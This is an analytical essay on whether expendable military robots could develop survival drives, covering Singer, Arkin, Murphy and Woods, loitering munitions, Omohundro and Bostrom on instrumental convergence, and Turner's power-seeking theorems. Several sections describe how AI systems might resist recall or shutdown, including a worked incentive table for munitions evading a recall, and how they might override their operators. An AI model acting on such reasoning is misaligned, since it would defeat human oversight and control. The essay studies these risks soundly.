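# Expendable military robots, survival drives and the risk of AI takeover

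## The claim that expendable robots will not revolt

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Fiction usually shows it as a robot revolt. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in the early 1920s, mechanical slaves rise up and kill all humans but one. Armies now use thousands of robots, some of them armed, so there is now a military version of the story in which the weapons attack the people who ordered them.

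A common-sense reply to the military version is that expendable robots will not revolt. Armies buy robots largely so that they lose machines instead of people. Many of these robots are *expendable*, meaning that their makers and users assume from the start that the machine may not survive its work and need not come back. It seems odd that such a machine would fight for its own existence, and odder that it would fight for control of the world. The reply is sensible up to a point, but it combines several things that can occur separately, and its exact wording matters.

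### Singer's four conditions

The American security scholar P. W. Singer put the reply into print in 2009. He was then at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and had spent nearly four years interviewing roboticists, generals, drone pilots and insurgents for a book on robots in war. The online magazine Slate asked him whether the revolt in the *Terminator* films could ever come true. In those films an AI network called Skynet, which the US military devised, turns on its masters and sets off a nuclear war. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, answered that four conditions would have to hold first:

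1. The machines would need "some sort of survival instinct or will to power".
2. They would need to be more intelligent than humans, yet have no good human qualities such as empathy or ethics.
3. They would need to fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help.
4. Humans would need to have lost every useful fail-safe, and with it any ability to override the machines or shape what they do.

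He doubted all four. His example for intelligence was his own Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that still couldn't work out how to get out from under the sofa. He also pointed to the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that could take off by itself, fly 3,000 miles, stay in the air for 24 hours and land, but was not self-sufficient because it needed people on the ground to refuel and repair it. He hoped that a generation raised on the *Terminator* films would see why fail-safes were useful.

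The condition about survival concerns a machine's goals rather than its abilities. Singer doubted that it would be met because most military robotics, he wrote, aims to replace human risk and loss with technology. His example was the PackBot, a tracked robot about the size of a lawnmower that soldiers in Iraq drove up to roadside bombs by remote control. He quoted a US military officer as saying, "When a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother." He concluded, "It would serve the very opposite goal to give our robots any survival instinct."

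Singer (2009), in *Wired for War*, tells the story behind the officer's remark so that the audience assumes the casualty is a man until the last line reveals it was a robot. A bomb-disposal team loses its bravest member to an explosion, and that night the commander writes a letter of condolence. In the book's fuller version, Singer identifies the writer as a US Navy chief petty officer and the addressee as iRobot, the firm near Boston that made the machine, a PackBot, and sold it for just under $150,000. The loss cost money, but no one had to visit a family. Giving the PackBot a fear of bombs would have made it unfit for the job.

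Singer conceded that a superintelligent machine might find a way around each barrier. Skynet manipulates and blackmails people into doing what it needs, and it rewrites its own software, which he thought "may be not so far-fetched" given the research then under way on "evolutionary" or self-educating AI. He added that humanity ended up with both Gandhi and Hitler, so nobody could guarantee that machines would develop only love and compassion. He also did not trust armies to heed novelists' warnings. The military had asked one robotics firm whether it could design a robot that looked like the Hunter-Killer from *Terminator*.

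In the end, though, he thought *The Matrix* was a better guide than *The Terminator*, because people already live within a technological system that few of them understand. In his view, machines would hardly need to plan a takeover when humans can't do anything important without them.

### What the roboticists told him

In an interview with Big Think, Singer sorted roboticists' answers into three kinds. Some called the idea of a robot revolt silly. They said that machines in science fiction get scared and lash out first, but real military robots have no survival instinct and would not care, since engineers build them specifically to die in war. Others told him not to worry because the software would probably crash just as the robots were deciding to revolt. A "pretty substantial minority", including distinguished people, thought a revolt possible someday. One Pentagon scientist told him that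 he was probably working on something that would kill or enslave his grandchildren, but saw no reason to stop because it was really cool stuff.

The answer about the crash is a joke, but it is hard to reconcile with the answer about instincts. Concluding that robots have no survival drive because nobody asked for one assumes that software contains only what its makers intended. Software that freezes at the decisive moment would be doing something its makers never intended, and everyday experience with computers suggests that this kind of failure is common.

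According to the Daily Herald's *Scientists debate possibility of a robot war*, a review of Singer's book, iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks expected no robot takeover because people would be part computer by then. His reason did not depend on robots being expendable, even though his company made the PackBot. The book also quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in the early 1990s that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

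As Singer repeated his argument to journalists, the wording drifted. TechRadar's *'When are the metal ones coming for me?'* gives the same four conditions and adds a limit of time: he thought them too high a barrier "in the short term". In Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won't Ever Happen*, the condition about superior intelligence has gone and a condition about surprise has come in. The machines would have to gain their advantages before people noticed, which Singer thought unlikely, since semi-superintelligent robots would come before superintelligent ones and someone would push back at each stage. (He allowed that the last stages might go by too quickly for anyone to see.)

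Singer makes a stronger claim about survival in the same Gizmodo interview, saying that nobody is building robots to have a survival instinct and that "they're actually building them to have the exact opposite". His PackBot example doesn't support a claim that strong. The exact opposite of a survival instinct would be an urge toward self-destruction, and the example shows only that an army will accept losing a PackBot.

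### Four steps, and where each could fail

All these versions rest on a four-step argument, and each step can be tested separately. This report states the steps using the term *survival drive*, which is broader than "instinct". It means any stable tendency of a machine to keep itself operating, whatever the source of that tendency and whether or not the machine feels anything.

1. The designers of military robots do not want a survival drive in them.
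2. So the robots have none.
3. So the robots lack a motive to revolt.
4. This will also hold for later, more capable AI.

Designers' intentions are the easiest thing to check, because armies write down what they order and what they permit. Singer was probably right about the PackBot of 2009, but he later gave evidence against his own claim. In a 2020 interview with Task & Purpose, *Futurist P.W. Singer on military computing, the mind-blowing rise of AI*, he said the US military had concluded that unmanned systems have the same right of self-defence as manned ones and may shoot back even with no human inside. Permission to shoot back is not yet a survival drive, but an army that grants it wants at least some of its robots to survive.

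Even if no designer wants robots to have a survival drive, the robots could still have one. A machine can get such a drive in at least four ways, and deliberate design is only one of them.

The most obvious way a robot could come to protect itself is by deliberate design, which happens even in harmless products. iRobot's engineers built the Roomba to return to its charger when its power runs low, because customers would get tired of a vacuum that kept stopping partway through cleaning.

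A drive to survive can also follow from a task. Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish a *final goal*, which an agent pursues for its own sake, from an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues because it helps to reach a final one. A courier who wants only to deliver a parcel still has a reason to avoid being run over on the way. Similarly, a machine with a mission may have a reason to keep running until the mission is done, which would make survival an instrumental goal even if nobody programmed it in.

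Some engineers now use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of human text, to plan actions and direct robots. Most people want to go on living, and they have written many stories about computers that resist being switched off. A model that has learned to continue such text may also have learned to imitate self-preservation.

The last source is selection. Suppose engineers make many versions of a program, keep those still running at the end of a trial, and build the next round from them. Whatever helped the survivors keep running will spread, even if nobody intended or noticed it. Animals got their fear of death in roughly this way. The "evolutionary" software that Singer mentions among his own doubts is an example of this kind of selection.

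An army's wish for expendable machines directly affects only whether designers deliberately give them a survival drive. A robot could still acquire one from its task, the text it was trained on or a selection process. Whether this has happened depends on the robot, and there is little opportunity for it in a remote-controlled PackBot because a soldier makes most of its decisions.

Some writers make an equally strong claim in the opposite direction. According to a book excerpt in the magazine Reactor, scientists argue that once AI reaches human level "it will have survival drives much like our own". It is doubtful that the drives would be so similar. A drive copied from human writing might well resemble the human one, but a drive that follows from a task would be rather different, since it should end when the task is finished or whenever the machine could serve the task better by being destroyed.

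### Motives other than survival

The inference from having no survival drive to having no motive to revolt has a gap. Singer's condition is "survival instinct *or* will to power", so showing that it fails requires ruling out both. The letter to the robot's mother rules out, at most, a survival instinct, and Singer offers no separate reason why an expendable machine would lack a will to power. Gizmodo's version names both alternatives, "to want power or fear the loss of power", but gives evidence only about survival. The Big Think interview omits the will to power.

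The phrase "will to power" is also ambiguous. If it means wanting power for its own sake, few people would expect to find it in a bomb-disposal robot, but a takeover doesn't require it, because a machine could seek control as an instrumental goal while pursuing an ordinary task. If it means seeking power for any reason, a takeover does require it, but it is much harder to say that a robot lacks it.

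People can be willing to die without being willing to obey. Singer predicted in his 2009 talk that suicide bombing would persist alongside robotic war, because bombers act on ethical and religious drives as well as tactical logic. A suicide bomber puts a cause above survival and is hardly less dangerous for it. A machine that does not value its own survival could in principle be just as determined to pursue some other goal.

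A survival drive need not lead to revolt. *Sci-Fi AI*, an essay from Florida A&M University, doubts that a military AI that cared about its existence would see its creators as the threat, especially if they had already given it control over much of their military. Such an AI would more likely worry about being destroyed in a war with other countries, and might cooperate with foreign AI systems to end war. This is speculation, but it reasonably suggests that the effects of a survival drive depend on where the danger comes from.

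A military robot can face danger from the enemy, which may destroy it, or from its own operator, who may issue a *recall*, an order to stop the mission, which can include an order to switch off. An insurgent's bomb destroyed the PackBot in the letter. In Singer's summary, Skynet goes to war because its frightened generals try to take it offline, and Skynet is the system in command, not one of the robots it sends out. Singer's evidence is therefore about danger from the enemy, while the scenario he fears is about danger from the operator, and we can infer little about a robot's tolerance of one from its tolerance of the other. A missile can fly to its own destruction while ignoring an order to abort, and a cautious scouting robot can flee from gunfire yet shut down when its operator tells it to.

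Designers have a reason to make some shutdowns difficult. Singer asked his audience in 2009 whether they would want a robot that Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, could walk up to and order to shut down. He made the same point to Gizmodo with the example of bin Laden reaching around the back of a robot and hitting the switch. An army therefore wants a robot that lets authorized people shut it down but resists anyone else, and the safety of that design depends on the robot's ability to tell them apart.

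### Whether the argument lasts

Singer's claim was about the machines of 2009, and he wrote of "most of the focus in military robotics today". He did not rely on expendability for later machines, and he granted that a superintelligent one might get around all four barriers. That concedes too much about one of them, the lack of a motive. A machine that already wants to take over might be intelligent enough to overcome the barriers of fuel, repairs and fail-safes, but a machine with no interest in surviving or ruling would have no reason to use its intelligence to acquire that interest.

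His remark about self-educating software is the more serious worry because it concerns how a machine acquires its aims. A designer who writes every rule can leave out self-preservation, but one who sets up a learning process has to find out afterwards what it has produced. A more capable system can also see more ways in which staying switched on, or gaining control of something, would help with its task. NDU Press (2015), the publishing house of the US National Defense University, published an article on what would follow if the sophistication of artificial agents rapidly exceeded that of their developers. The developers' intentions would then be a poor guide to the agents' aims.

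Singer told Task & Purpose in 2020 that people might one day have to decide whether to fight or salute their "metal masters", but that in his lifetime he expected an industrial revolution and no robot revolt. This is a forecast about timing, and the fact that a robot will let itself be blown up does little to support it.

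## Bomb-disposal robots and the case for machines that do not protect themselves

The PackBot, Singer's own example, fits his claim about survival instincts better than almost any other military machine because a soldier steers it by remote control, watching its camera feed from a safe distance. The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, wrote that the ground robots used in Iraq and Afghanistan "rely on soldiers to control them remotely" during reconnaissance and bomb disposal. *Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009) calls robots for armies and bomb squads an extreme example of machines that lack the means to protect themselves, because their designers leave every safety matter to the operator.

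Such a robot can still be very hard to destroy. Strange Horizons, an online magazine, describes a TALON, a similar robot from the firm Foster-Miller, that fell from an Army Humvee into a river, survived unharmed and drove up onto the bank. Another TALON worked at Ground Zero for 45 straight days without maintenance after the September 11 attacks. Foster-Miller estimated that its products had carried out about 20,000 explosive-removal operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. This toughness is a property of the hardware, like a truck's, and is not evidence of what the machine is trying to do.

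A remote-controlled robot such as the PackBot has no goals of its own. The soldier operating it wants to clear the road, and once the soldier puts down the controls, the robot has no reason to go on, go back or get out of the way. It lacks a survival drive because it lacks any drive. That is also why it will roll up to a bomb, stop when its operator tells it to and never seek power, and the same would be true of any simple tool.

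So the PackBot is weak evidence about machines that plan. A robot could have an instrumental reason to survive, like the courier's, only if it had its own task and could compare ways of doing it. The PackBot can't show what such a robot would do. The US military already wanted machines that would do more on their own and, according to The New Atlantis, planned to make at least a third of its vehicles fully autonomous by 2015.

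### Arkin's case for a robot that can wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has a different reason for leaving self-preservation out, one that does apply to robots that make their own decisions. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that armed robots that choose when to fire could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. The first reason he lists is that they do not need "self-preservation as a foremost drive, if at all".

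Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint sees someone approaching who may be an attacker or a frightened civilian. Waiting could get him killed, so fear pushes him towards firing early, even though he may kill an innocent person. If a robot takes his place, only a machine is at risk, so it can hold its fire until the threat is clearer, and its commander can even sacrifice it to find out whether the person is an attacker. Arkin concludes that the robot has no need for a "shoot first, ask-questions later" approach.

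A simple calculation, which is not Arkin's, shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the probability that the person is an attacker, *C* the harm of killing a civilian, and *L* the harm of losing whoever or whatever stands at the checkpoint. Firing does less expected harm only when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). That threshold is 50 percent for a soldier who values his own life and the civilian's equally, and about 99 percent for a robot worth a hundredth of a life. The calculation leaves out anyone else the attacker might kill. If other soldiers are standing behind the robot, *L* is large again, so Arkin's argument is strongest for a robot working alone.

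His other reasons don't depend on survival. Robots may come to have better battlefield sensors than people, and they can combine information from many sources faster. Designers can leave out anger and panic. Robots also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information into what one already believes. Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot in a mixed team could also report soldiers who break the rules.

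Arkin compares machines with human soldiers and does not expect the machines to be perfect. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe software meant to put this restraint into practice. They call it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the part of the program that proposes an action and the parts of the robot that carry it out, and it checks each proposal to use lethal force in a fixed order:

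1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it may not fire, though it can act to become more certain.
2. Firing must break none of the prohibitions that the programmers have taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, such as the ban on attacking cultural property.
3. Some rule of engagement must positively require firing. The mere absence of a prohibition is not enough.
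4. The program then searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a way to stop the target with the least harm to bystanders. If it finds no proportionate option, it does not fire.

None of these steps gives any weight to the robot's own survival, although an army could add this through the rules of engagement. Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. They assumed that a robot can estimate how certain it is of a target, which they admitted was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

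Arkin's argument improves on Singer's by giving an army a moral reason to leave fear out of a robot that could otherwise have it. Singer pointed out only that an army has no use for a frightened bomb-disposal robot. Arkin's governor can block a shot, but it cannot check whether the robot's planning software has come to treat the robot's survival as useful for the mission. Like Singer's, his argument is about danger from the enemy and does not settle the question of recall.

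### What his laboratory asked the public

In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots* (2007), Arkin and Moshkina distinguished two kinds of armed robot. One is an extension of a soldier, who makes every decision to kill. The other is an autonomous agent that makes its own decisions about lethal force, either in support of a mission or "for the robot's own self-preservation". The paper takes no position on whether anyone should build the autonomous kind. Arkin's laboratory later recommended an armed robot without self-preservation, which suggests that designers can choose whether a robot protects itself.

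The paper introduced an online survey in which respondents saw a definition of a robot that needs no direct human involvement beyond being given a mission, and that makes its own decisions "consistent with its mission", including decisions to use lethal force. The definition did not mention self-preservation, so we can't infer from the answers whether people would accept a robot that kills to save itself.

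*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) surveyed how people felt about handing control to military robots and analysed 430 sufficiently complete responses. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and 116 had none of these. On average across six roles, such as sentry duty and direct combat, 85 percent accepted a human soldier, 73 percent a robot under a soldier's control and 51 percent an autonomous robot. For taking human life in various kinds of warfare, the figures fell to 68, 56 and 33 percent. The respondents had volunteered, often after seeing notices in robotics newsletters or press articles, so the percentages do not represent any country's population.

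When asked which emotions might benefit an ethical military robot, 36 percent of respondents chose fear, compared with 59 percent for sympathy and 11 percent for anger. Over a third therefore saw some use in an emotion that Arkin wanted to leave out, though the question did not distinguish between a robot's fear for itself and its fear for others.

The survey also asked whether an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, and 59 percent agreed that it should. Moshkina and Arkin took this to mean that most respondents cared more about a robot behaving ethically than about it staying under human control. Refusing to shoot is far less worrying than refusing to stop, but in both cases the robot overrides the operator's judgment with its own, and it can do so without caring about its own survival.

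### The case for robots that duck

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, thought that robots like the PackBot protected themselves too little. They argued this by rewriting the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

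Asimov's robots have a survival drive, but it ranks below obedience. If a person orders such a robot into a minefield or tells it to switch itself off, it must comply unless a human would come to harm as a result. At least in theory, then, a machine with a survival drive can still be expendable and accept a recall.

Murphy and Woods were surprised that many expensive robots on the market did not obey even this weak third law, even though a cheap Roomba could detect stairs. They considered remote control a poor substitute because the operator sees the scene through an interface, with a delay, and may be tired, overloaded or under great stress. They compared the robot to an astronaut on another planet who has to ask mission control for permission to duck.

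Engineers had known of a remedy, *guarded motion*, since the 1960s. A person drives the robot, but onboard software blocks moves that look dangerous, such as those that would cause a collision, unless the person explicitly orders them. By the late 1980s engineers had developed this into something like reflexes. Murphy and Woods suspected that cost was the main obstacle, because guarded motion requires extra sensors and customers were "wildly overconfident" that nothing would go wrong.

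Some military vehicles already had protection of this kind. Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* (2005) describes XUV 12, an experimental vehicle that General Dynamics Robotic Systems built for the US Army. Its four onboard computers ran nearly a million lines of code that were supposed to let it drive from one point to another without hitting a boulder or going over a cliff, although it seemed about to hit a tree during the magazine's visit. Avoiding cliffs is a small survival drive in the broad sense, and the engineers included it because a wrecked vehicle can't reach its destination.

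Guarded motion weakens Singer's remark that a survival instinct would defeat the purpose of military robots. A commander may gladly lose a PackBot to a bomb that would have killed a soldier, but losing it down a stairwell on the way to the bomb achieves nothing. An army that buys expendable robots therefore has good reason to want them to avoid pointless damage. Guarded motion helps them do so, and the army can still send a robot to its destruction because an explicit order overrides the software.

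Murphy and Woods also changed the condition on self-protection. Their third law would give a robot "sufficient situated autonomy to protect its own existence", meaning enough freedom to respond to its surroundings, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to other agents. For example, a robot that notices trouble might act at once and then hand control to its operator. They worried about abrupt handovers because decades of research on autopilots and other automation had linked such handovers to accidents.

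Murphy and Woods would allow robots to be less obedient than Asimov's in one way, because they accept that people will not always have complete control. Their example is an aircraft whose software stops the pilot from overriding some protective commands when there is very little time to react. Their second law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so it might ignore a hacker completely, much as Singer wanted a robot to ignore bin Laden. Designers would have to decide in advance when the machine may overrule a person and whom it should obey. If they got either decision wrong, the robot could protect itself from its rightful operator. Murphy and Woods offered their laws to stimulate debate and said the second and third would need new research.

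Their advice conflicts with Arkin's less than it first appears to. They want a robot to avoid collisions and falls, and he doesn't want it to shoot people to save itself. One machine could meet both requirements, and Arkin lists robot survivability among his own research interests.

### Soldiers who do not want to lose their robots

Arkin wrote that a commanding officer could use a robot in a self-sacrificing way "without reservation", but officers and soldiers do sometimes have reservations. *The Quiet Professional*, Julie Carpenter's 2013 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, is the best-known research on this. Carpenter individually interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. According to Nature World News (2013), they came from every branch of the military.

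Carpenter found that the technicians did not expect the same things of a robot as of a human teammate, but in some cases they ascribed human traits to it. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) reports that they often gave their robots names and genders and showed a kind of empathy for them. IEEE Spectrum's *Soldiers Can Get Emotionally Attached to Robots* adds that they described frustration, anger and even sadness about their robots, but said that attachment did not affect their performance.

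Carpenter was less sure. "You don't want someone to hesitate using one of these robots", she said in University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says*, and she wondered whether robots that look more like people or animals would make the problem worse. Her study does not show that anyone hesitated. It relies on self-reports from 23 people, who may not notice, or may not admit, that affection has changed a decision. Some of the anger may also have been ordinary annoyance at losing a useful tool.

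Soldiers' behavior after losing a robot looks more like grief than like the relief of the officer Singer quoted, who was glad that nobody had to write to a robot's mother. Barber (2013), in *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute*, reports that destroyed robots have received gun salutes and Purple Hearts, the American medal for troops wounded or killed in action. Macmillan (2010), in *The Hurt Blocker*, describes Gordon, a bomb-disposal robot that went to Iraq in the summer of 2007. Within three months Gordon came back in a box, after a bomb went off about ten feet away while it was searching an intersection. Macmillan writes that soldiers name most of these robots and send many of the destroyed ones home draped in American flags, with letters.

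Gordon's unit still sent it to look for the bomb, and held the ceremony only afterwards. In a case that the journalist Joel Garreau described in the Washington Post in 2007, reluctance to see a robot destroyed did stop a test. The roboticist Mark Tilden had built a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* reproduces the passage in which the robot lost a leg with each mine, got up and carried on with the legs it had left. Tilden was delighted when it was dragging itself forward on the last one, because it was doing exactly what he had designed it to do. The Army colonel in command could not bear to watch and stopped the test, calling it "inhumane".

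This is a journalist's account of one officer at one test, and a colonel who knew the mines threatened his own troops might have let the robot continue. Still, the colonel stopped the test while Tilden's robot had a leg left, which shows that a person may protect a machine designed to be lost, even when the machine has no tendency to protect itself. Singer reasoned from what an army wants when it buys robots, but the decision to sacrifice one falls to whoever is in command that day.

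## Loitering munitions and the reason a mission gives to survive

A *loitering munition* flies over an area until it finds or receives a target, then destroys itself in hitting it. A survival instinct would seem less useful in this weapon than in almost any other machine an army buys, so it should be the best example for Singer's argument. It is also a good test of the standard reply to Singer, because losing the munition before impact could ruin its mission.

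One of the smallest loitering munitions is the Switchblade 300, made by the American firm AeroVironment. A soldier carries it in a backpack, launches it from a tube and then has roughly 10 to 20 minutes, depending on the version, to choose a target using its video feed. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" function, which lets the soldier break off an attack shortly before impact and pick another target.

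The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, needs far less supervision. Its crew launches it from a canister towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It can circle for hours while its sensor searches for radar signals, and it dives at the transmitter when it detects a suitable signal. Nobody approves the individual target, and because the original Harpy is a fire-and-forget weapon, its crew cannot call off the dive. The company later built the Harop, which adds a camera and an operator who can abort a dive and send the weapon back to circling. The company says the Harop can stay up for as long as nine hours.

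Although these three weapons are equally expendable, operators can recall the Switchblade and the Harop during an attack but not the original Harpy. The difference comes from the radio link that engineers gave the first two and left out of the Harpy, not from motive. An autopilot that keeps a Harpy from stalling is a survival drive only in the limited sense that XUV 12's cliff avoidance was. None of the three compares different ways of carrying out its mission or predicts how a recall would affect it, unlike the machines that the reply to Singer is about.

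### The chess robot and the plug

The best-known form of the reply appeared a year before Singer's article, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He used the example of a seemingly harmless robot that plays chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, such a robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Arkin had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some of his listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a text on Omohundro's website, Omohundro responded by telling the audience that even chess robots could be harmful.

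Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) spells out the reasoning in answer to roboticists who tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine:

1. The robot rates possible futures by the chess it plays and wins in them.
2. A future in which someone has unplugged it contains no more chess, so that future gets a very low rating.
3. The robot chooses whichever action has the best expected rating. Keeping the plug in the wall therefore becomes a goal, although nobody told the robot to value the plug.
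4. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it does better by stopping the roboticist permanently. Nothing in its rating of futures counts murder as bad.

Fear plays no part in this argument. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood it and explained it to friends, while audience members at some of his lectures had stood up red in the face. He defined a drive as a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he allowed from the start that careful designers might remove it.

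The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, generalized this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this *instrumental convergence*. His examples include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

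Bostrom's remarks on self-preservation answer Singer almost directly. He accepted that designers may build an agent that places "no final value whatever" on its own survival. But he argued that if the agent's goal lies some way in the future, there are many scenarios in which it must still exist to help achieve that goal. It would then value its survival as a means, at least to some degree and under a fairly wide range of conditions. Leaving the survival instinct out of a military robot removes survival as a final goal, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the robot having that goal.

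He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He pointed out that few people have a drive to file their tax return, though most have good reasons to.

Bostrom added a qualification for software agents. Because they may be able to switch bodies easily or make exact copies of themselves, preserving a particular physical object "need not be an important instrumental value" for them. Keeping the same final goals would matter more. Suppose a *controller*, the program that decides what a machine does, runs on a server and flies fifty munitions. It could lose any of them without much harm to its goal. An order to abandon the mission is closer to a change of goal than to the loss of a body, so by Bostrom's reasoning, the controller would have more cause to resist it.

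### What the reason is worth

A simple formula shows how the strength of this reason depends on the situation. Let *G* be the value of the mission to the machine, *p* the chance that the mission succeeds if the machine keeps operating, and *q* the chance that it succeeds if the machine stops. Then

incentive to keep operating = *G*(*p* − *q*).

The numbers below are invented, with *G* set at 100.

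| Situation | *p* | *q* | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone munition is still searching | 0.80 | 0 | 80 |
| The same munition is over its target and can detonate or fly on | 0.30 | 0.95 | −65 |
| Enemy fire or a recall removes one munition out of ten | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| A recall removes all ten | 0.80 | 0 | 80 |

While the lone munition searches, the mission depends on it. If it crashes, is shot down or is recalled, the target will not be hit, so the munition has a strong reason to avoid all three. Once it is over the target, detonating immediately succeeds 95 times in 100, while flying on risks letting the target escape. The munition then has reason to destroy itself, so its survival drive lasts only as long as the search.

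One munition out of ten has very little reason to protect itself, because the other nine can do the job almost as well. This supports Singer's intuition about expendable machines, and in this case it extends to a recall, because the formula gives the same incentive whether the enemy or the operator removes the munition. If the munition could ignore the recall only by flying out of radio range, and this wasted fuel worth 5 points to the mission, its incentive of 2 would be too small to justify doing so, though a lone munition would still do better to fly out of range.

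Recalling all ten brings the incentive back to 80. The first loss removes 2 points, so the other nine must remove 78, or nearly 9 each on average. If an operator recalled the munitions one by one, there would therefore be more reason to resist later on than at the start. Only a system that plans for the whole group has the full incentive of 80. If the other nine turn back, a munition that decides only for itself can save only the part of the mission that it could complete alone.

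So a group of machines can have a strong reason to resist being called off even when each machine, as one of many, is nearly indifferent to its own destruction.

All of this rests on strong assumptions. The machine has to be able to plan, which means it can predict how a recall would affect the mission and has some way to prevent the recall. It also has to care only about the mission and count a recall as a failure, which is what setting *q* to 0 in the last row means. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, gives a related condition, that the incentive to survive depends on the system predicting a worse result for its goal if it is destroyed. A Switchblade makes no such prediction, so it has no incentive to survive, and the values of 80 and 2 don't apply to it.

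### What Turner and his colleagues proved

Omohundro and Bostrom made their argument in ordinary prose. Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a related mathematical result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), and people who say that mathematics supports the argument often mean this result. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad sets out the result in a slightly simplified form, then criticises it.

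The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. It has a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward that the agent receives whenever it is in that state. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to a next state. Later rewards count for less, by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy gives the largest discounted total reward.

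Turner and his colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total that an optimal policy collects starting in state *s*, and E stands for the average. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

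They then compare states by the options each leaves open. If, after some relabelling of states, every pattern of future visits available from state B is also available from state A, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions. By a second theorem, if two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the larger region contains a relabelled copy of the smaller, then moving into the larger one is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you take any beliefs about the rewards and shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger region as favour the smaller.

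A small example, not taken from the paper, shows why shutdown does badly in such a count. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three places and stay there, and one of them is "off". The places are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and "off" is worth the most in two of the six possible orders. A patient agent therefore switches itself off in two cases and stays on in the other four. With ten places of different value, "off" is best in only one case in ten. Shutdown is rarely the best choice because it leads to only one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among all the others.

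The theorem assumes an agent that acts optimally in a finite environment, with rewards that depend on its state. It applies to shutdown only if the model represents shutdown as a dead end. It counts arrangements of rewards and gives no probability that an engineer or a training process will produce any of them. Turner and his colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

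A loitering munition that detonates also reaches a dead end, since it has no further options. By the same reasoning, most arrangements of rewards would steer a munition away from detonating, yet engineers could easily choose one of the rare arrangements that favour it. Counting arrangements is therefore of little use for predicting behaviour when somebody picks the rewards on purpose, but it is more useful when nobody thought about the choice. An engineer who rewards hits has made detonation attractive, but may not have thought about the value of a recall.

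Thorstad makes a similar point with an example in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, or that he is lucky he didn't. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to arrange the values so that he does something bad, but it hardly changes the chance that he will. That chance depends on how an agent comes to have its values, which Turner's model leaves out.

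He also describes a trick he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep. The agent can move around the network but never leave it. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then favours going to Dreamland. Turner's defenders could accept this and have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. Or they could say that a clever agent would see that counting sheep is no better than being off. That answer seems more sensible, but it implies that the number of states was never a good guide to what a clever agent would do.

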